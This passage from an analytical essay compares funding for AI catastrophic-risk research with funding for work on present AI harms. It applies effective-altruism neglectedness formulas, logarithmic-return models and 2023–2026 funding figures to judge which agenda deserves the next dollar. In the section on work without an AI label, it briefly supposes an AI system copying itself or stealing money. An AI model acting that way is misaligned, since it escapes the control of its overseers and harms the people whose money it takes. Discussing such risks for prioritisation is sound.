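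The comparison also sets a pledge against a forecast made up mainly of grants. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. Humanity AI's pooled fund has awarded $8 million to named recipients, and the MacArthur Foundation has separately announced $10 million in aligned grants. Other members may have made aligned grants too. In September, Humanity AI (2026) opened its $10 million call to American nonprofits, particularly those new to AI. Their projects can challenge an AI system or build one, so some of the money may go to neither agenda. The MacArthur Foundation says the coalition is still inviting other funders, which could raise the total.

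### The formula behind neglectedness

People in effective altruism use a formula to turn counts like these into priorities. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* credits it to Coefficient Giving. The formula breaks the good that an extra dollar does into three factors:

good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ share of the problem solved) × (share solved ÷ percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

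These factors are scale, tractability and neglectedness. Scale is the value of solving the problem. Tractability, which 80,000 Hours calls solvability, is how much of the problem a given percentage increase in resources would solve. Neglectedness is the percentage by which each extra dollar increases a field's resources. For example, $1 million adds 1 per cent to a field that has $100 million and 0.1 per cent to one that has $1 billion. If a field already has W dollars, its neglectedness is 1/W.

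The middle terms cancel, so the formula is always true, but it is useful only if people can estimate the factors separately. The formula is simplest when returns are logarithmic, so that every doubling of resources solves the same additional share of the problem. MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, write this as X = a log W, where X is progress, W is the work done and a is a constant. The extra progress per unit of added work is a/W, so tripling the money already in the field cuts the value of the next dollar to a third.

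Owen Cotton-Barratt, then a researcher at Oxford, gave a theoretical reason to expect this pattern. His argument applies to fields with many separate problems whose costs range widely and have little to do with the value of solving them. For example, a field might have ten problems that cost $100,000 each to solve, ten that cost $1 million each and ten that cost $10 million each, all equally valuable to solve. If people start with the cheapest, the first $1 million solves ten problems, the next $10 million solves ten more, and the last ten take another $100 million.

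The pattern weakens if people can't tell which problems are easy. In one of Cotton-Barratt's models, researchers work on 100 problems at once, and doubling the total investment from 1,000 units to 2,000 reduces the value of the next unit by a factor of 1.4, compared with the factor of 2 that logarithmic returns predict. With 200 problems, the value falls by a factor of 1.9.

Drug research also provides some real-world evidence of logarithmic returns. Cotton-Barratt notes that the number of new drugs approved in the United States has grown roughly linearly while spending on drug research has grown exponentially. Logarithmic returns would produce this pattern, although he accepts that approvals may have slowed for other reasons.

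### When one agenda has three times the money

Suppose agenda A has $300 million a year and agenda B has $100 million. An extra $1 million increases A's resources by a third of 1 per cent and B's by 1 per cent. If the two problems are equally large and equally tractable, the money does three times as much good in B as in A. The table varies those two assumptions.

| Scale of A's problem compared with B's | Tractability of A compared with B | Value of an extra dollar in A compared with B |
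|---|---|---|
| Equal | Equal | One third |
| 3 times | Equal | Equal |
| 10 times | Equal | 3.3 times |
| 10 times | One third | 1.1 times |
| Equal | One third | One ninth |

Differences in scale can easily outweigh a threefold difference in funding, because estimates of scale can differ by far more than that. 80,000 Hours uses a scoring system in which two points represent a tenfold difference. A problem that receives $100 million a year scores 6 for neglectedness, and one that receives $1 billion scores 4. The $80 million for catastrophic risk in 2023 scores 6.2, and the $1.77 billion for 2026 scores 3.5. Humanity AI's $100 million a year scores 6, so the gap between the agendas in 2026 is 2.5 points. 80,000 Hours treats a difference of 3 points or less in the total score as a close call, so by its standard even 18 times as much money doesn't settle which agenda should get the next dollar.

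The choice of values can produce a much larger gap. 80,000 Hours judges problems mainly by their effect on future generations. It gives the same score to cutting the risk of extinction by 0.01 per cent as to saving ten million years of healthy life every year. Someone who accepts that exchange rate, and thinks advanced AI could well cause extinction, will probably favour work on catastrophic risk even though its funding has grown. Someone who puts less weight on future people, or thinks extinction very unlikely, could favour work on discrimination. 80,000 Hours admits that such exchange rates are extremely uncertain and depend on people's values.

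A problem also usually looks more neglected when it is defined narrowly. Silva's data include 27 papers mainly about surveillance and policing, and the conference study includes 101 on the subjects most closely tied to catastrophe. A campaigner on either side could quote the small number as evidence of neglect, but to use it in the formula, they would have to estimate scale for the same narrow problem. Someone who counts only research on police surveillance must also count only the harm from police surveillance.

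### From a small share to neglect

The formula doesn't include percentages such as the 2 per cent of AI research that concerns safety, though people often infer neglect from them. A field with $100 million scores the same whether the surrounding industry spends $1 billion or $1 trillion. The industry's size matters only if it changes the amount of harm. It plausibly does for both agendas, since wider use of AI exposes more people to faulty decisions and more capable systems could do more damage. Anyone who argues from the percentage still has to show this link.

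Low funding can also mean that donors looked at a problem and found nothing useful to fund. Cotton-Barratt gives the example of perpetual motion machines, which would be wonderful to have, but hardly anyone works on them because they are impossible. In the extreme case where all donors shared the same values and knew the same facts, they would move money from less useful causes to more useful ones until an extra dollar did equal good in every cause they funded. Knowing how much a cause received would then not help anyone decide where the next dollar should go.

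The best reply is that donors have different values, so some causes lack money for bad reasons. 80,000 Hours argues that society undervalues future generations, which would leave catastrophic risk underfunded even if donors were well informed. Advocates for people harmed by current AI can make the same argument. A family that loses benefits because of faulty software has little money and few lobbyists, so markets and governments may give its losses too little weight. In both cases, the reason for the shortage is better evidence of neglect than the shortage itself.

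### Young fields and all-or-nothing problems

Returns may not be logarithmic in young fields. Cotton-Barratt cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler that compared the number of leading contributors to a field with its total number of contributors. It found logarithmic returns in mature fields and square-root returns in new ones. With square-root returns, the value of the next dollar falls more slowly as funding grows. If both agendas followed this pattern and were otherwise equal, an 18-to-1 difference in money would make an extra dollar for present harms about four times as valuable as one for catastrophic risk, compared with 18 times under logarithmic returns.

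Some projects have increasing returns, at least at first. A group that audits welfare software might need $2 million for engineers, lawyers and access to data before it can publish anything. The first $1 million would then achieve nothing without the second, so a small gift to the poorer field could be wasted. 80,000 Hours replies that increasing returns are more likely within one organisation than across a whole problem, and that early work has extra value because it shows whether a problem is solvable. Cotton-Barratt remarked in 2016 that the first book on superintelligence mattered far more than the 101st would. Both agendas are now past that earliest stage.

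Alignment could be an exception if a partial solution leaves most of the danger in place. Each necessary piece of research would then be equally valuable, however much money the field already had. MacAskill and colleagues show that if progress is proportional to work, the next researcher achieves as much as the average one, so the money already spent is no reason to go elsewhere. They suggest dividing the progress from the next unit of work by the average progress per unit over the whole solution, a ratio they call leverage. A high ratio means that easy problems remain, even in a field with many researchers.

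Defenders of the usual formula can answer that donors care about the chance of success. 80,000 Hours treats a 10 per cent chance of solving a whole problem as equal to solving a tenth of it for certain. On that view, research can be valuable years before anyone has a full solution, and researchers still tend to pursue the most promising ideas first. This reply is persuasive if researchers can recognise promising ideas, but it is weaker for alignment than for drug research because alignment researchers have no past solutions to learn from.

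### How much money a field can use

The formula should count only the resources that people can put to work, because unspent money reduces no risk. Dividing the $486 million from 2025 by that year's 1,100 safety workers gives about $440,000 each. Dividing the $1.77 billion for 2026 by the same 1,100 workers gives $1.6 million each. The number of workers has grown since 2025, and some of the money will pay for computing power or be spent in later years. But the increase suggests that the supply of skilled people now limits the field more than funding does.

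The neglect score depends on whether effort is measured in staff or dollars. On the 80,000 Hours scale, 1,100 staff scores about 6 and $1.77 billion scores 3.5. The organisation advises using the lower score, because that is where most of the resources are. A career adviser might reasonably use the higher one, because if money is plentiful and researchers are scarce, another capable researcher could help a great deal even though another dollar would not.

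Donors can reasonably answer that money can create capacity. Fellowships train new researchers, and higher pay can attract people from AI companies. This takes time, and Chuzeville's model assumes that the safety field could use only $0.92 billion in 2028, however much it received. The same limit could affect work on present harms. Humanity AI's pool had no executive director until July 2026, so doubling its pledge that spring might have added little to what community groups received that year.

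### Growth and the timing of money

People can keep repeating a claim of neglect after fast growth has made it out of date. Recorded funding for catastrophic risk rose from $80 million in 2023 to $1.77 billion in 2026. If returns are logarithmic, an extra dollar in 2023 was worth about 22 times as much as one in 2026. The real difference is smaller, because the 2026 total covers more funders and counts many multi-year commitments in full, but it is still large.

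Growth is also a reason to act early. Cotton-Barratt (2015) argued in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* that, all else being equal, people should prefer earlier work on existential risks, partly because they expect others to join later. A donor who expects funding to keep rising should therefore give now.

A defender of more spending could add that the danger has grown along with the budgets. If danger from AI systems and funding both rose tenfold, an extra dollar would be worth as much as before under logarithmic returns. Nobody can measure danger precisely enough to test this. Present harms may also be growing as more employers and public agencies adopt AI, but Humanity AI's pledge is fixed at an average of $100 million a year unless new members join.

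### Work without an AI label

Much of the protection against AI harms comes from people who would not appear in a count of AI research. A regulator that enforces anti-discrimination law can act against a biased lender whether a person or a program made the decision. Courts hear claims about wrongful arrests based on face recognition, some of them brought by civil-rights groups. Work outside AI research also helps reduce catastrophic risk. Disease monitoring helps against an epidemic caused by a pathogen designed with AI, and ordinary cybersecurity makes it harder for an AI system to copy itself or steal money.

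80,000 Hours usually leaves indirect effort, meaning useful work that isn't labelled as work on the problem, out of its neglectedness score. It accounts for this work under solvability instead, reasoning that doubling direct effort achieves less if others are already doing most of the useful work. Suppose a problem receives $100 million under an AI label and $900 million of equally useful work without one. Doubling the labelled money increases the real total by only 10 per cent. If returns are logarithmic, an extra dollar achieves a tenth of what it would if the $100 million were the only funding.

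That adjustment is sound but hard to make, because it requires judging how useful the other work is. A regulator with a large budget but no software engineers, for example, may do little about a biased program. Leaving out that work probably matters most for discrimination, fraud and epidemics, which have long-established institutions, and least for loss of control over AI, because few organisations worked on anything similar before AI safety existed. Counts of labelled work may therefore exaggerate the neglect of present harms more than the neglect of loss of control.

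### Three meanings of neglect

Part of the dispute is about the word "neglected". Cotton-Barratt prefers "uncrowdedness" because people sometimes call a problem neglected when they mean that it deserves more resources. Oesterheld (2020) similarly argues that people tend to measure whichever kind of neglect is easiest to measure, and that it is hard to infer the value of an extra contribution from that measure. In the AI debate, a "neglected" agenda can be one with little money in absolute terms, relative to the harm, or relative to spending on AI capabilities.

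Grant totals, government budgets and staff counts help show how neglected a cause is in absolute terms. By these measures, catastrophic risk was a small cause in 2023 but is no longer small by philanthropic standards. 80,000 Hours puts yearly funding at about $300 billion for global health and under $100 million for efforts against factory farming. The 2026 figure for catastrophic risk, $1.77 billion, is more than 17 times the factory farming figure but less than 1 per cent of the global health figure. Humanity AI's yearly average is close to the factory farming figure. Work on present harms as a whole must receive more than that, since universities, governments and other foundations also fund it. The evidence therefore doesn't show that total funding for present harms is tiny.

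None of the counts measures harm, so they can't show whether either agenda is neglected relative to the harm at stake. The estimate that 5 per cent of GDP could be worth spending on existential risk is an attempt to account for harm from catastrophe, but it depends on an assumed 1 per cent chance of death. A comparable estimate for present harms would require valuing wrongful arrests, lost jobs, fraud and invasions of privacy, and working out how many of them AI caused. Without both estimates, anyone who says that one agenda gets too little for the damage at stake is making a judgement about probabilities and values.

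Cotton-Barratt distinguishes how much the world should spend on a problem in total from where the next dollar should go. In his analogy, the first gold miner should go to a small patch that is easy to reach, but most miners should end up at a large deposit that takes more work. Similarly, a foundation's next grant might do the most good by funding an inexpensive audit of welfare software, even if governments should spend more in total on preventing catastrophe. The reverse could also be true if an urgent safety project lacked money while present harms required large permanent budgets for courts and regulators.

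Shares of papers and company staff help measure neglect relative to AI capabilities, and both agendas look small by these measures. In most of the paper counts, each agenda makes up between 2 and 8 per cent of AI research. The 373 safety staff were at most 3.4 per cent of the employees at their four companies. The total giving expected for catastrophic risk in 2026, $1.77 billion, is less than Thinking Machines Lab raised in its first funding round. These comparisons support Bengio and colleagues' request that companies and public funders spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use, but they don't show that a third is the right amount. Much capabilities spending goes on chips and buildings, and safety and ethics work does not necessarily need to grow in proportion to that spending.
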